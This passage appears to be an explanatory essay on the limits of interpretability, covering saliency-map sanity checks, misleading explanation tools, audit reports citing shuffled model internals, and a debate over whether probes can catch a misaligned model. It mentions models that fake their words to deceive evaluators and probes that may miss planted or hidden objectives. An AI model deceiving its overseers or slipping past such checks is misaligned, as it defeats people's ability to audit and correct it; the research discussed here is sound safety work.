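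Some other maps changed numerically but still looked right, because they multiply each pixel by its gradient. In an image with pixel values (0, 0, 1, 1), the first two products are zero whatever the network has learned, so the outline of the object survives. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that judging explanations by eye is misleading. They compared the problem to explaining a diagnosis from a CT scan. If the explanation stays the same after someone reassigns the diagnoses at random, it does not explain the link between scan and diagnosis.

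*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found the tests less decisive, because their results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed too when the images were designed to contain several objects, only one of which determined the answer. The paper also noted that nobody knows what the "correct" map looks like in general, and Nanda complained about the same lack of ground truth four years later.

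Even a sound tool can mislead its users. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted income from census data, one of two common explanation tools, and a tutorial. They had planted faults in the data, such as replacing the age of a tenth of the high earners with 38, which made predictions jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed this, and only one noticed that three job categories were duplicates. In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Participants leaned toward deploying a model even when shown nonsensical explanations, although experienced ones did so less. Kaur et al. (2024) reported that several other studies had found similar misuse and excessive trust among both lay users and professionals.

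*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers a company that has to explain a decision to someone who may want to contest it, such as a rejected applicant. The company has a motive to avoid a challenge. Many explanations fit the same decision, and none is uniquely correct, so the company can choose one that the applicant has no way to challenge, without manipulating the explanation method.

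Much of this applies to the methods safety researchers use now. The random-network test for sparse autoencoders is Adebayo's test in a new setting, and it exposed a similar weakness in the usual scores. A developer that publishes readings of its own model also chooses the layer, the tool and the examples. Šekrst and Geld fear that fluent descriptions could make excessive trust worse.

*White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* shows how this could happen in AI governance. In the study, a language model wrote 600 audit reports about passages of AI policy, with only the supplied evidence varying. Some reports drew on readings of a model's internals, while control reports received readings shuffled among cases, which had the right format but were irrelevant. Reports that cited the shuffled readings could sound just as plausible, and citing more internal evidence did not make a report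 more valid. On average, five human reviewers found reports that combined the policy text with internal evidence the most useful.

But today's methods have checks that the old ones mostly lacked. Saliency maps gave people a picture to look at, while researchers can now replace a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California and see whether it answers "Sacramento". They can also plant a behavior in a model and count how often auditors find it, and for tiny networks they can prove a bound on accuracy. The argument that any explanation will do is also weaker for causal claims, because a critic with access to the model can check whether removing a component changes the output. There may still be no right answer about what to call that component. A rejected loan applicant had no such access, and most members of the public still don't.

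### Three positions on the inspectability problem

People who have thought about these problems disagree about whether reading internals escapes the inspectability problem, inherits it or reduces it.

| Position | Main reason | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes | A model can fake its words but would find it much harder to fake its computation. | Nanda, before he changed his mind. Amodei comes close, but as a goal for future methods. |
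| Inherits | People still have to define, name and judge what they find, and may lack the concepts to do so. | *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. Šekrst and Geld, about written descriptions of activations. Pierucci and colleagues, about concepts that people lack. |
| Reduces | Internal evidence has different weaknesses from behavioral tests, so it can catch some of what they miss. | Nanda since 2025. Apollo Research. Seth and Sankarapu, if their pilot succeeds. |

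In the worked example, the disagreement is about how often the probe fails to flag a bad model. Someone who thinks that internals avoid the problem expects good methods to bring this rate close to zero. Someone who thinks that they fully inherit it expects a rate near 95%, the same as for clean models, so that the lack of a flag would carry no information. The middle position covers every rate in between, including 40% and 90%, which would justify very different decisions about release.

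The results so far fit the middle position, but the figure that a developer needs, for an objective that nobody planted, remains unmeasured.

Seth and Sankarapu say they would give up much of their case if trials over two or three years showed that probes, interventions and before-and-after comparisons were no better than well-designed behavioral tests at telling an aligned model from a skillfully misaligned one. These trials would require models that researchers had identified as misaligned in some other way, and for now researchers mostly have to make such models.
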